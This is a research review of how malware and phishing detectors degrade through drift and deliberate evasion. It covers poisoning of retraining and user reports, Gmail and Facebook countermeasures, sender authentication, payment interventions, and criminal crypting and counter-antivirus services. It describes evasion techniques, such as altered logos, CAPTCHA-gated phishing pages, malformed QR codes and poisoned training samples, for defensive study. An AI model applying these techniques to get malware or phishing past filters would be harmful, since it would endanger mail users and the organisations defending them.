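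Following earlier research, Kalný and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change in malware: natural evolution, such as bug fixes and new functions; environmental changes, such as a new compiler; and evasive changes, such as packing or encryption. New malware families also appear. Harmless software changes too, but an analysis of Android apps that they cite found that this contributed very little to lost accuracy. New legitimate mail contributed more in Hakim and colleagues' phishing tests.

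New families are common in recent Windows malware. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) examined monthly samples from 2024 and found that 27% to 50% of each month's families had been absent the month before. Some of these may have been older families returning, and the percentages are of families, not files. A new family may also appear for reasons unrelated to detection, such as a new criminal group writing its own program.

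The evidence about changes within malware families is conflicting. Kalný and colleagues cite a study that found no significant drift within a few families. But in the experiment by Berruz Chungata and colleagues, accuracy fell even though the classifier had trained on both families and one family's files never changed. Some of the loss must therefore have come from changes in the other family, although the tuning makes its size uncertain and the data do not show why the malware's developers made those changes.

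The way researchers build a dataset can also produce changes in accuracy that look like drift. EMBER's developers deliberately included more elusive malware in the 2018 data, and the classifier's score fell in January 2018. Dates are unreliable too, and Kalný and colleagues excluded about 10% of their files because the dates were inconsistent. Labeling may also miss the most successful evasion, because Kan and colleagues counted an app as harmless if no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged it, so malware that evaded every product would be labeled harmless.

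Researchers can use malware collections to measure how much accuracy a detector loses, but can seldom tell how much of the loss is due to evasion. The collections usually record what a file contains and roughly when it appeared, but not which detectors its author was testing it against. To identify deliberate adaptation, researchers would need to know when a defence changed and whether malware then changed in the way that defeated it. Hotmail's researchers had such evidence for spam, because spammers abandoned numeric codes soon after filters began to detect them.

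### Attacking the retraining process

Routine retraining corrects mistakes that someone notices and labels. An attacker who knows how an operator selects files for labelling can try to keep evasive malware from being selected, or submit files designed to be selected. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested both approaches in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*.

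In these experiments, a classifier classifies every new file while a drift detector ranks the files by how unusual they are, and analysts usually examine the top 500, about 8% of the new files for BODMAS. A malicious file escapes only if the classifier labels it benign and the drift detector ranks it below the top 500. The attacker trains substitute models on a tenth of the victim's training data and can increase 17 of the 2,381 feature values.

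Against the classifier alone, larger changes to the files raised the attack's success rate from 78% to 100%. When a drift detector called CADE was added, increasing the changes beyond a certain size could make the attack on both less successful. CADE measures how far a file is from the centre of each class, and the altered files stood out because they resembled neither known malware nor ordinary harmless files.

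Another drift detector, Transcendent, was more vulnerable to large changes designed to fool the classifier. In this study it measured a file's distance from the boundary between the classes, so a file far inside the harmless side looked like a clear case, however strange it was. Transcendent was easiest to evade when it used the same kind of neural network as the classifier, so a detector that measures something quite different from the classifier should give better protection.

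In the poisoning attack, the attacker submits harmless programs containing an unusual pattern of features. Analysts correctly label them harmless, and the operator adds them to the training data because they are unusual. The retrained classifier then treats the pattern as a sign of harmless software. Adding a pattern of up to 50 features to Android malware got 72% of files past the original classifier and 88% past one retrained with 4,000 poisoned apps.

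Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the combined attack less successful. CADE has to represent each training file accurately enough to reconstruct it, and there was not enough room near the centre of the harmless class for so many similar files. CADE so moved files with the pattern further out, where they looked unusual again. Yang and colleagues assumed that every file added during retraining came from the attacker, which made poisoning easier than it would normally be. They also altered feature values rather than building working programs.

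Li and colleagues tested AdvDA, a detector designed to cope with drift. It converts each Windows program into an image and retrains every month on old malware plus 500 recently labelled files. During retraining, it adjusts its internal features so that old and new files become hard to tell apart. The researchers attacked five successive monthly versions with two methods. A gradient attack used full knowledge of the detector to make small changes to the image, while MalGuise used only the detector's scores and altered the program itself. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, with and without adversarial retraining.

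| Version of AdvDA | Gradient attack | MalGuise |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly updates only | 100% | 13% |
| Also trained on gradient attacks | as low as 3.2% | no consistent improvement |
| Also trained on recent malware altered by MalGuise | 100% | 5.1% |

Monthly updates did nothing to stop the gradient attack, although an attacker would still need to find a working program that matched the altered image. The updates probably did not cause MalGuise's low success rate. Li and colleagues attribute it largely to the image network, which is insensitive to small local changes, and MalGuise evaded MalConv with more than 90% of the same kind of malware.

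Protection against one attack did not carry over to the other, and sometimes it did not carry over even to a stronger form of the same attack. When the researchers quadrupled the permitted change to the image, the best version trained on the smaller changes let through 70% of malware on average, at a false positive rate of 2%. Extending the MalGuise training to older malware reduced that attack's success rate to 3.2%, but detection of unaltered malware fell by 32 to 44 percentage points. Each monthly update also took 18.4 hours instead of about 15 minutes.

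Acharya and Zhang looked for attacks that would leave no sign of drift. Using BODMAS and full knowledge of a classifier, they altered the feature values of malware while penalising changes that made it look different from the original. They then compared the classifier's scores before and after. One of their measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is

KS = max |F(t) − G(t)|

where F(t) and G(t) are the shares of original and altered malware that score below t. With very small changes, KS was 0.018 without a penalty and 0.012 with a penalty on the size of the change, and neither attack raised an alarm. Another penalty, meant to keep the altered files statistically similar to the originals as a group, increased KS to as much as 0.087 and did raise one.

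However, a low KS limits what the attack can achieve. If KS is 0.012, the share of malware that passes cannot have risen by more than 1.2 percentage points at any threshold. Larger changes got more malware through but also produced a clearer signal.

This comparison leaves out an advantage that real attackers have, which is that an operator monitors all incoming files together and cannot separate the malware in advance. If one attacker's files make up 0.1% of the total, getting them all past the classifier changes the overall distribution of scores by at most 0.001. The drift detector would probably miss such a small change, and retraining would help only after someone found the malware another way, such as by investigating an infected computer.

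## What operators of large mail services report

Malware collections seldom record when a defence changed or how attackers responded. Companies that run large mail services know when they deployed each filter, can watch senders react, and receive reports of mistakes from users, but they publish little of this information. Ferrara (2019) suspects in *The History of Digital Spam* that much of the best work on spam detection stays secret because companies want to keep their lead over competitors and avoid helping spammers. Their published accounts are good evidence that an attack occurred or that a company used a particular defence. They are weaker evidence of how well the defence worked, since outsiders can't check the figures and companies have little reason to publicise failures.

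### Learning from users' reports

Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, in *The War Against Spam*, a short paper from about 2007, describe the system that protected Gmail and Google's other mail services. It combined hand-written rules, rules inferred by machine learning, clustering (grouping similar items) and a reputation score for each source of mail, such as a network address or a domain. In a simplified version,

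reputation = ham from the source / all mail from the source

A source that had sent 200 legitimate messages and 9,800 spam messages would have a reputation of 0.02. Google immediately labelled mail from sources with very low reputations as spam, so a spammer using such a source would gain nothing by rewording the message. The counts came partly from the filter's classifications and partly from users clicking "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". Google updated reputations continuously, which acted as a very fast form of retraining.

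A determined phishing campaign could change its sources and wording every hour, so the researchers concluded that a filter had to learn quickly from few examples. User reports provided those examples, but many people rarely or never sent any. Suppose 1,000 copies of a new spam message reach inboxes and 300 recipients report it. If the training program treats every unreported message as legitimate, it will train the filter on 700 mislabeled copies. Legitimate mail wrongly marked as spam is harder to correct, because many users hardly ever look for it in their spam folders. Google chose training messages using several heuristics that the paper does not describe.

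Most of this was retraining, with users supplying the labels and engineers choosing the features. But retraining on incoming mail could not counter everything spammers did in response. As more services began to verify senders' domains, spammers opened thousands of accounts at reputable free mail services, whose outgoing mail passes verification. They got past CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated programs) by paying people to solve them or tricking people into doing so. Google's engineers had to recognise that spammers wanted to send mail from domains with a good reputation, and then filter outgoing mail as well.

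### False reports

Spammers can submit false reports to a filter that learns from users. Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that Google regularly saw some of the most advanced spammer groups report large amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is more direct than the poisoning Nelson and colleagues tested in the laboratory, where the organisation labelled the attack messages correctly. Bursztein does not say how much mail the attempts involved or whether any of them succeeded.

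He recommends three safeguards. The first limits how much any small group of users or network addresses can contribute to the training data. If 50 accounts each report 10,000 spam messages as legitimate, they produce 500,000 false labels, but a limit of 20 reports per account cuts this to 1,000. An operator can also give each additional report from the same user less weight.

The second safeguard compares a new classifier with the old one before release. The operator can run both on the same live mail without acting on the new one's verdicts, or try the new one on a small share of the mail. Kaspersky's comparison of old and new scores is similar. The third safeguard is a fixed set of carefully chosen attacks and ordinary messages that every new classifier must classify correctly. This test would expose a broad loss of accuracy but could miss an attack on one company's mail, like the accuracy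 tests that Kaspersky's poisoned model passed.

The software applies these safeguards automatically, but people first had to anticipate that spammers would try to change the filter's training as well as evade its current rules. The limits also assume that having many accounts is expensive, because a spammer with enough accounts can stay below the limit on each one.

False reports can also harm legitimate senders. Bursztein advises operators never to penalise someone on user reports alone, because attackers will use reports against competitors or for revenge. He adds that the apparent beneficiary of an abuse may be innocent. For example, attackers sometimes bought fake "likes" for other people's content to hide their own activity or get those people punished.

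### Limiting what spammers can test

Taylor and colleagues rejected two features that would have helped users, because the features would have revealed scores to spammers who sent themselves test messages. Sorting the spam folder by score would have helped users find wrongly blocked mail, and putting scores in message headers would have helped people who read their mail in other programs. Researchers later used header scores of this kind to copy Proofpoint's classifier. However, when scores are hidden, users find and report fewer mistakes, so the filter gets fewer training labels.

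Bursztein recommends giving as little feedback as possible, delaying it, and limiting how often each account or network address can test the system. These limits encourage spammers to buy accounts and use infected computers. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, a survey of criminal markets by Thomas, Huang and colleagues from Google and several universities, reports that requiring a phone number raised the price of Google accounts from roughly $30 to $500 per thousand, although sellers later found easier ways to obtain foreign SIM cards.

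The median attack that Lowd and Meek ran on their maximum entropy filter took about 10,000 queries. If a service cut off each account after 100 test messages, that attack would need 100 accounts, which would cost $3 without phone verification and $50 with it. Neither price would stop a spammer who expected to send millions of messages, though the delay might give the operator time to retrain the filter.

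Gmail also combines several defences, and a message has to get past all of them. Bursztein lists a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep neural network and some techniques that he keeps secret. One spammer tried to evade them with a good-word attack. When a message contained several attachments of the same kind, Gmail showed only the last one, so the spammer filled an earlier, invisible one with the names of many reputable domains. As in the attack on PDFrate, the classifier read material that the victim's software did not display. With more spam samples, the filter might eventually have stopped treating those domain names as signs of legitimate mail, but a person who understood the trick could address its cause.

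### Reading disguised words

In 2023, Google announced RETVec, a way of turning text into numbers that is meant to stop misspelled words from getting past a filter. It encodes each word from its characters instead of looking it up in a fixed vocabulary. A small neural network, trained on deliberately altered text, then gives similar numbers to a word and its misspellings. A classifier that has learned to treat "pills" as a sign of spam can therefore do the same for a version with a swapped letter or a lookalike character from another alphabet.

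Google replaced the text encoder in Gmail's spam classifier with RETVec and reported three results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Spam detection rate | 38% higher |
| False positive rate | 19.4% lower |
| Use of TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips) | 83% lower |

Google did not publish the rates behind the 38% figure. If it is a relative increase in the share of spam caught, the old classifier caught at most about 72%, since 0.72 × 1.38 is about 1. Gmail as a whole was already blocking far more than that, so the figure probably describes one component, and the improvement in Gmail's overall results must have been much smaller. Google also did not report separate figures for disguised and ordinary spam, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from resistance to misspelling.

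RETVec, a text encoder from Google, is an example of better features. Google's engineers knew which disguises spammers used and trained the encoder to ignore the differences those disguises create. It contains no information about what spammers want and offers no obvious protection against a message that a language model has reworded in correct English.

### How Facebook hid its responses

In *Facebook Immune System* (2011), Facebook engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla describe software that checked 25 billion actions a day, including messages, posts and friend requests. They divide the contest with attackers into four phases. Attackers control the first two, and Facebook tried to shorten these and lengthen the other two.

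| Phase | What happens | How Facebook tried to change its length |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The attack spreads unnoticed | Shorten it with user reports and searches for unusual activity |
| Detect | Facebook has noticed and is preparing a response | Shorten it by adding new features and classifiers without restarting the system |
| Defence | The response works and the attacker has not yet adapted | Lengthen it by hiding the response |
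| Mutate | The attacker looks for a way around the response | Lengthen it by using features that are expensive to change |

Facebook hid its response from attackers by letting a suspected phishing account see its own messages while concealing them from everyone else. An attacker who checked only that account would believe the messages had arrived. Facebook also tried to mislead attackers who set up test accounts to check delivery. Giving attackers false feedback serves the same purpose as delaying feedback, which Bursztein recommends.

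Facebook chose features partly by how much it would cost an attacker to change them. Phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines, and when Facebook filtered these, the phishers added punctuation, formatting codes and images. Facebook responded by drawing on user reports, signs of unusual disguises and the messages' network addresses. Changing addresses cost more than changing text because it required infected computers or proxies (machines that relay traffic) around the world. Attackers later used the same resources to defeat features based on where people logged in. Addresses were useless against malware on a victim's own computer, so Facebook relied more on reports from the victim's friends.

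Stein and colleagues often considered speed more important than accuracy. They would rather accept a 2% false positive rate today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, than wait a day for a 1% rate when it affects 100,000. In one phishing attack, the system did not detect the campaign until the eighth hour, by which time the attackers had used stolen accounts to capture more. The laboratory experiments on spam and malware mostly measured accuracy on a fixed set of items, so they provide little evidence about the value of a quick but imperfect response.

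Software did much of the routine work. The Australian broadcaster SBS reported that 30 people oversaw the system but that it could learn and act without their approval. But analysts decided how to combine the classifiers' scores and how to treat each kind of offender. They returned stolen accounts to their owners, deleted fake ones, and taught real users who sent unwanted friend requests how to behave. These policies depended on the reason for the abuse as well as its content. A Facebook engineer who joined the Recon & Response team in 2011 wrote that it investigated the most urgent attacks and built new defences between them. The attacker model was therefore quite detailed, but most of it was in the policies and the staff's knowledge.

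*Deep Entity Classification*, a later paper from Facebook by Xu, Goossen and colleagues, suggests that this work remained necessary. It states that detecting abusive accounts requires both enough labelled examples and carefully engineered features that attackers cannot easily manipulate.

### Verifying the sender

Reputation works only if the filter can identify who sent a message. Mail services use two main checks for this. SPF lets a domain list the servers that may send its mail, and DKIM adds a digital signature. DMARC builds on both by letting the domain's owner ask other services to reject messages that fail, quarantine them or take no action.

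Senders were slow to adopt email authentication. In January 2012, Google (2012) estimated that DMARC protected the domains behind 15% of the non-spam messages in Gmail. Ten years later, Gmail began requiring some form of authentication for all mail. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, writes that this cut the number of unauthenticated messages users received by 75%. He also announced that from February 2024, anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses would have to meet stricter rules by authenticating their mail, letting people unsubscribe with one click and keeping spam complaints low. Google set the complaint threshold at 0.3% of messages.

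Google's 2024 results, reported in Dark Reading's *Time to Get Strict With DMARC*, show that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a reduction of 265 billion so far that year. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* adds that 50% more bulk senders followed Google's recommended security practices. These figures show that senders complied, but they don't measure how much spam decreased. Some of the missing messages were probably legitimate mail that senders had started to authenticate, and some spammers could have started authenticating theirs too.

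The DMARC requirement was also weak, because senders could comply with a policy of taking no action. Dark Reading reports that the share of DMARC domains with an enforced policy fell from 18% to less than 14% in a year. The share could have fallen without existing owners becoming less strict, because most new adopters chose the weakest option, often for fear of losing their own legitimate mail.

Companies that sell authentication services have published other discouraging figures. BetaNews' *Less than eight percent of top domains implement the toughest DMARC protection* cites one vendor's finding that 7.7% of the 1.8 million most popular email domains asked receivers to reject mail that fails DMARC checks. DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* classified 69.6% of about 5.5 million domains as vulnerable to email fraud in February 2026. Both vendors benefit if domain owners worry about email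 fraud, and their figures count a little-used domain the same as one that sends millions of messages. Google has meanwhile tightened enforcement, and mail that breaks its rules has faced temporary or permanent rejection since November 2025, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

Sender authentication improves a feature the classifier uses, rather than retraining the classifier. The idea came from engineers who saw that attackers could hide among careless legitimate senders. Once those senders identify themselves, a missing or false identity becomes a better sign of abuse. But authentication shows only which domain sent a message, and spammers can register new domains, as they did when Microsoft introduced SenderID. The filter therefore still has to evaluate the domain's reputation and the message itself.

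### Disconnecting botnets

Another way to reduce spam is to disable the computers that send it. Spammers often use botnets, networks of infected computers that receive instructions from control servers. If a hosting company disconnects those servers or investigators take them over, the infected computers can no longer receive instructions from the spammers.

Thomas and colleagues review several attempts to shut down botnets. In 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a company that hosted control servers for some of the largest botnets. Spam fell by more than 35%, but over the next five months the spammers moved their servers elsewhere. The MegaD botnet returned to its original operation within one month of a takedown. The takedown of Rustock was more successful. Botnet owners could often rebuild quickly because other criminals sold access to infected computers, so a takedown had a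 lasting effect only if replacements were hard to obtain.

These operations depended on investigators learning how a botnet received its instructions, and used neither retraining nor better features. The investigators did not have to know what the spam advertised. The operations stopped spam before any filter had to classify it, but spammers still had a reason to send it.

### Following the money

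Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), looked for a part of the business that spammers could not easily replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010 and visited the sites, concentrating on those selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and counterfeit software. Most spammers earned a commission by advertising these products for organisations that ran the shops and handled payments.

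The researchers then made more than 100 purchases. They obtained payment details for 76 of these, and the payments went through only 13 banks. To estimate each bank's importance, they assumed that all of a seller's sites used the same bank, as their purchases almost always suggested, and weighted each seller by the amount of spam advertising it.

| What the seller needs | Share held by the largest suppliers | Replacement |
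|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One registrar had almost 40% of the domains | Often under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Web hosting | One provider hosted just over 10% of the web servers | From about $30 a month |
| Bank account for card payments | Three banks handled over 95% of the goods | At least five days, with setup fees and a risk of losing money the bank has withheld |

Levchenko and colleagues concluded that payments were the weakest point. They suggested that banks issuing cards to American customers could refuse certain transactions with the banks that served these sellers. A small number of test purchases would update the list of those banks faster than sellers could open new accounts.

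Companies and card networks soon tried a related approach. As Savage (2013) explains, an investigator buys a counterfeit product and uses the transaction to identify the seller's bank. The brand owner complains to the card network, which passes the complaint to the bank. The bank is responsible for the seller under its contract with the network and risks fines if it does nothing. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that sellers generally stopped using an account within a month of a complaint, even if they had used it for a long time.

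*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tracked 40 seller organisations for two years. For accounts that had gone out of use, the table shows where the researchers' later purchases from the same sellers went.

| Later purchases | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
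| Never succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints usually forced sellers to change banks, which could cost them more than $1 million in withheld revenue, but did not usually put them out of business. Purchases began to fail after 38% of the complaints about counterfeit software, compared with 13% of those about medicines. The software complaints had targeted every seller and every new account, and a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the programs paying spammers to advertise such software had closed. The complaints about medicines were less thorough, and the medicine business was larger and more profitable. The numbers are small, and brand owners did not choose their targets at random, so the difference could have several causes.

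Sellers responded by trying to detect test purchases. Some telephoned new customers, asked for identity documents or refused cards from particular banks. Stricter checks also drove away genuine customers, just as a stricter spam filter blocks more legitimate mail. After one seller began demanding photo identification, an affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were going through.

Of all these measures, payment intervention depended most directly on understanding attackers' aims. Researchers inferred from how the business worked that spammers would stop advertising a product if nobody could pay for it, and brand owners and banks acted on this without needing a classifier to recognise the messages. The method worked against spammers who sold goods through card networks, but not against every kind of spam. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) describes scams in Gmail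 that include fake invoices and threats of violence. An investigator can't expose these with a simple card purchase, and Thomas and colleagues note that Bitcoin has no central payment company that could close an account.

### How much spam reaches Gmail users

In December 2024, Wen reported that Gmail was blocking more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Kumaran had given the same percentage in 2023 and said that Gmail blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. *5 scams to watch out for this holiday season*, an earlier Google post by Bradley, includes both figures. These figures imply that up to about 15 million unwanted messages a day still reached inboxes. Across Gmail's 2.5 billion users, that averages at most one message per person every five or six months, although some people undoubtedly received far more.

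Google's claim to block "more than 99.9%" of spam is hard to interpret as a measure of progress. If the share of spam getting through fell from 0.09% to 0.01%, users would receive a ninth as much, but Google could still say "more than 99.9%". Google also does not explain how it counts the spam it misses. Its count can include messages that users report or that the company identifies later, but not those that nobody recognises.

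According to Wen, users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes during the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, despite a large increase in email traffic. He credits security features that Google introduced that year, including a language model trained on spam and phishing. The bulk-sender rules had also taken effect since the previous season, so the comparison can't show how much each measure contributed. The figure also depends on people noticing and reporting scams, and the most convincing ones are probably the least likely to be reported.

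## What malware authors and phishers are seen to do

Laboratory attacks on classifiers often rely on gradients, exact scores or thousands of test submissions, but criminals may not need any of these. Evidence of what they do comes mainly from phishing pages and emails that somebody eventually caught, surveys of people who run machine-learning systems, and police action against suppliers of evasion tools.

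### Phishing pages that confused a deployed detector

At a July 2022 seminar on the security of machine learning, participants from industry told academics that real attackers guess. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) checked this claim against the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning.

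*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes one such detector, which compares a web page's appearance with that of well-known brands' pages and calculates its confidence that the page is imitating one of them.

| Confidence | What happens to the page |
|---|---|
| High | The detector treats it as phishing |
| Middle | It joins a queue for a security analyst to inspect |
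| Low | The detector treats it as harmless |

In July 2022 alone, the detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers attribute most of the failures to ordinary variation that the detector's developers could not have predicted. They also looked for deliberate tricks in a small subset of the remaining pages. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, a copy of a public case record, lists 11 of these tricks. The table shows the seven most common.

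| Change to the page | Times observed |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropped logo | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo image | 13 |
| Different logo image | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |

A phisher can make any of these changes in an ordinary image editor, without access to the detector. Some may be accidental, since careless copying can also blur or stretch a logo.

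According to the case record, other parts of the company's system caught the pages. However, Draganovic and colleagues received a batch of pages from late 2022 that had reached users. Most were poorly made. The researchers showed a selection of good and bad ones to 126 people without mentioning phishing. The best pages fooled almost everyone, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised the worst. An alteration that gets a page past the software may therefore also alert the victim, which limits its usefulness to the phisher.

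These cases show that simple tricks can work against a deployed detector, but they are much weaker evidence that nobody uses advanced ones. The researchers studied pages from the middle of the detector's confidence range. If a phisher had used a gradient attack to push a page into the low range, the detector would have treated it as harmless and no analyst would have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such attacks.

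Their other cases suggest why attackers might not bother. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first layers are meant to stop attacks that need many attempts. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also delays its response, so a spammer may get no usable feedback. Google similarly limits probing of Gmail.

The number of queries is also a poor measure of the time and effort an attack takes. In the 2021 phishing contest, the team that won with 320 queries was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 queries but submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of web pages. A criminal whose page will be online for only a few hours might prefer the faster method. Researchers have seldom measured time or effort. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three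 gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case about network intrusion detectors, which look for signs of an attack in network traffic. Outsiders normally cannot see such a detector's gradients or query it, so the paper considers it more practical to make simple changes without knowledge of the model.

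### Altered logos and outdated lists

In a larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2025), Ji, Lee and colleagues tested seven published detectors on phishing pages from the same period. They collected about 451,000 pages that had been online between July 2021 and July 2023, and inspected 6,000 of those that got through, 1,000 for each of six detectors.

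For the four detectors that compare logos, between 35% and 76% of the missed pages differed visibly from the brand's usual page. Some had no logo, and others had extra text or different colours. Outdated logos accounted for 19% of the pages missed by one detector, Phishpedia, whose list of known logos was incomplete. After the researchers added other versions of the logos, Phishpedia detected 88% of phishing pages that imitated brands on its list, up from 74%. Much of the apparent evasion was therefore due to gaps in the logo list.

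Ji and colleagues then altered the logos on the genuine pages of 110 brands and gave the pages lookalike web addresses. They made some visible changes and used standard attack methods to calculate others that people would hardly notice. The table shows the share of pages that two of the detectors still caught.

| Logo | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 68% | 24% |
| Calculated changes | 59% | 21% |
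| Visible changes, all kinds | 53% | 19% |
| Logo removed | 11% | 1% |

Removing the logo worked far better than calculating a subtle change to it, so phishers have little reason to learn gradient-based methods. However, a page without a logo may look less convincing.

The researchers found possible signs of more advanced methods. One fake Facebook logo looked authentic but differed from the original in places that may have influenced the detector. Many other missed logos scored just below the detection threshold. Those scores are weak evidence, because a good copy will usually score near the threshold and the researchers looked only at copies that fell below it.

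### What practitioners report

Surveys of people who build or protect machine-learning systems have found some attacks but little preparation for them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), based on interviews at 28 organisations, found that most lacked the tools to detect or respond to attacks on machine learning. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), based on 15 interviews, found evidence of partly automated fraud against working systems. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a questionnaire study, describes the attacks reported in those interviews as rudimentary.

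Franziska Boenisch and colleagues surveyed practitioners' awareness of security. Their sample was 83 people according to the questionnaire study, but 72 according to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026). *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that almost two thirds of the participants rated security as important or very important, but 24% had heard of none of the four kinds of attack the survey named, which included evasion and poisoning. According to the same paper, most research on attacks concerns evasion, whereas practitioners worry most about poisoning and the theft of their models.

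These samples are small and cover many uses of machine learning, so they provide little evidence about antivirus companies in particular. A low number of reported attacks is also hard to interpret when a quarter of respondents would not know what to look for. A developer who has never heard of evasion may record a disguised item as an ordinary classifier error.

### Phishing emails that reached employees

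*A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues) studied messages that had passed every filter at five companies in the travel industry. The companies receive more than 60 million emails a month, and their security products remove 17%. Employees report about 14,000 of the rest as suspicious, and analysts confirm that about 500 of these are malicious, or roughly one in every 100,000 delivered messages. The table shows what the 5,181 malicious messages from January to October 2024 contained or led to.

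| Content or destination | Share |
|---|---|
| No link or other web content | 49.6% |
| A working page with a fake login form | 29.9% |
| An error page | 15.9% |
| A page that required some action by the visitor | 4.5% |
| A file download | 0.1% |

Messages in the largest group were generally meant to start a conversation. In one, the sender posed as a partner company's billing department and demanded an urgent reply about an overdue balance. A filter has little to examine in such a message except ordinary business language.

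Many of the other messages hid evidence from the filter. Of 1,267 messages meant to steal passwords, 74% led to pages protected by Turnstile, a free service that legitimate websites use to keep out automated visitors. A scanner that fails the check never reaches the fake login form, so a better classifier would not help. Some messages contained QR codes, which employees would normally scan with their own phones, outside the company's defences. In 35 cases, the code was malformed in a way that phones could read but some email filters could not. Boulila and colleagues tested this trick on three leading email security products in April 2024, and two missed the link. Both vendors have since fixed the problem.

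Phishers also prepared for checks on the sender, and every message passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Filters often distrust newly registered domains. The median phishing domain was about 24 days old when its messages arrived, which is under the 90-day limit that several security firms use, but 102 of the 522 domains were older than 90 days.

Two of the tricks resemble laboratory attacks. At least 270 messages had long random text after the fraudulent request, similar to the padding that researchers tested on spam filters twenty years earlier. Pages linked from 103 messages shifted all their colours very slightly, perhaps to mislead software that compares screenshots. Of the tricks in the study, this is the most similar to the small image changes that researchers calculate with gradients. But the phishers applied the same fixed shift to every page, so they did not need a model to calculate it.

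Boulila and colleagues could not tell which trick got any particular message past the filters. Sending few messages may have helped as much as disguising them. In nearly three quarters of the messages with working fake login pages, the page imitated the company's own, and the typical phishing domain appeared in only one reported message. Retraining on user reports works well when thousands of people receive the same spam, but a campaign this small may end before the filter has any examples to train on.

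### Packing and private testing

Malware authors can buy help with evasion. "Crypting" services disguise a customer's malware, typically with a packer, so that the program's original contents reappear only when it runs. Counter-antivirus services then scan the disguised file with many antivirus products and report which ones detect it. If too many do, the customer can have the file disguised again before sending it to anyone.

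The number of products that detect a file gives attackers a rough score. EvadeHC, the PDF attack that received only verdicts, had to construct its own. If 12 of 30 products detect a file and only 4 detect the next version, the customer knows that the disguise is improving without knowing how any of the products work.

Scan4You ran from at least 2009 until 2016 and had thousands of users. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* explains how it differed from legitimate scanning services, which share information about uploaded files with antivirus companies. An attacker who tests malware on a legitimate service therefore also gives defenders a sample. Scan4You promised its customers anonymity and did not share their files, so they could test malware against antivirus products without giving the vendors new examples for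 retraining.

Testing could also be automatic. The developer of Citadel, a malware toolkit that infected more than 11 million computers, built Scan4You's scanning into it. Another customer used the service to test malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from a retailer's shops. A US court put the total loss at $20.5 billion when it sentenced Scan4You's operator, Ruslans Bondars, in 2018.

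Similar services continued to operate after the prosecution. On 27 May 2025, police in the United States, the Netherlands and Finland seized four domains and a server belonging to one group of them. CyberScoop (2025) identifies the services as AVCheck, a counter-antivirus service, and two related crypting sites. ITPro's *AVCheck cyber crime service snared in police takedown* describes AVCheck as one of the largest services of its kind. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, investigators made undercover purchases to confirm what the sites were for, and court documents link the services to known ransomware groups. As with the test purchases that exposed spammers' banks, the investigators identified a supplier that many criminals shared. Neither official statement includes data on whether malware became easier to detect afterwards.

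This market also helps explain why attackers might not need gradients. According to a comment that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, the expensive part for criminals is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no recognisable trace, rather than optimising one evasive example. A crypting service spreads that expense over all its customers, who don't need to know anything about machine learning. Criminals have also begun using language models to write or rewrite malware.

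### What classifiers learn from packed files

Static classifiers often score well on collections full of packed malware, even though packing seems to be a serious problem for static analysis. The classifiers may just be detecting the packer. Suppose 800 of 1,000 malicious files are packed, but only 200 of 1,000 harmless ones are. A classifier that flags every packed file will be right 80% of the time without having learned anything about what the programs do. It will also flag every harmless program whose developer used a packer, often to protect the code from copying.

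Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) investigated this in *When Malware is Packin' Heat*. They used packed programs found in circulation, as well as harmless and malicious programs that they packed themselves so that both classes had the same packers. The use of a packer then no longer revealed whether a program was malicious. The classifiers could still distinguish the two classes to some extent, so packers leave some useful information in the file.

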